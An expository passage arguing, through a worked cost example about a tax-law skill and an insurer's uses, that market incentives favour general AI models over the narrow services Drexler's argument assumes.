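A provider can profit from keeping a skill that few of its customers need. Suppose it has 1,000 customers who each pay $500 a month, and the model's knowledge of tax law adds $1,000 a month to its computing costs. Only ten customers need that knowledge. It adds nothing to performance for the other 990, so Drexler's formula would exclude it from their services. But if the provider removed it and those ten customers left, it would lose $5,000 a month in revenue to save $1,000.

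The provider could sell the other 990 customers a version without tax law, but it would have to test two models and keep two sets of machines busy to save at most $1,000 a month. Buyers also have reasons to prefer general models. An insurer that uses one model for letters, translations and summaries of claims doesn't have to build three specialized ones, and it can add a fourth task within hours.

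Competition on price can make a general product smaller and cheaper without making it narrower. Drexler's argument assumes that a builder optimizes each service for one task, but the builder of a general product optimizes one model for everybody's tasks at once. The insurer then restricts its copy with instructions, which cost almost nothing and don't remove the model's knowledge of tax law.

Narrow models have the best prospects where a company has an enormous number of similar queries, or where the model has to run on a small device. Even there, removing a skill saves money only if the company can then use a smaller model.
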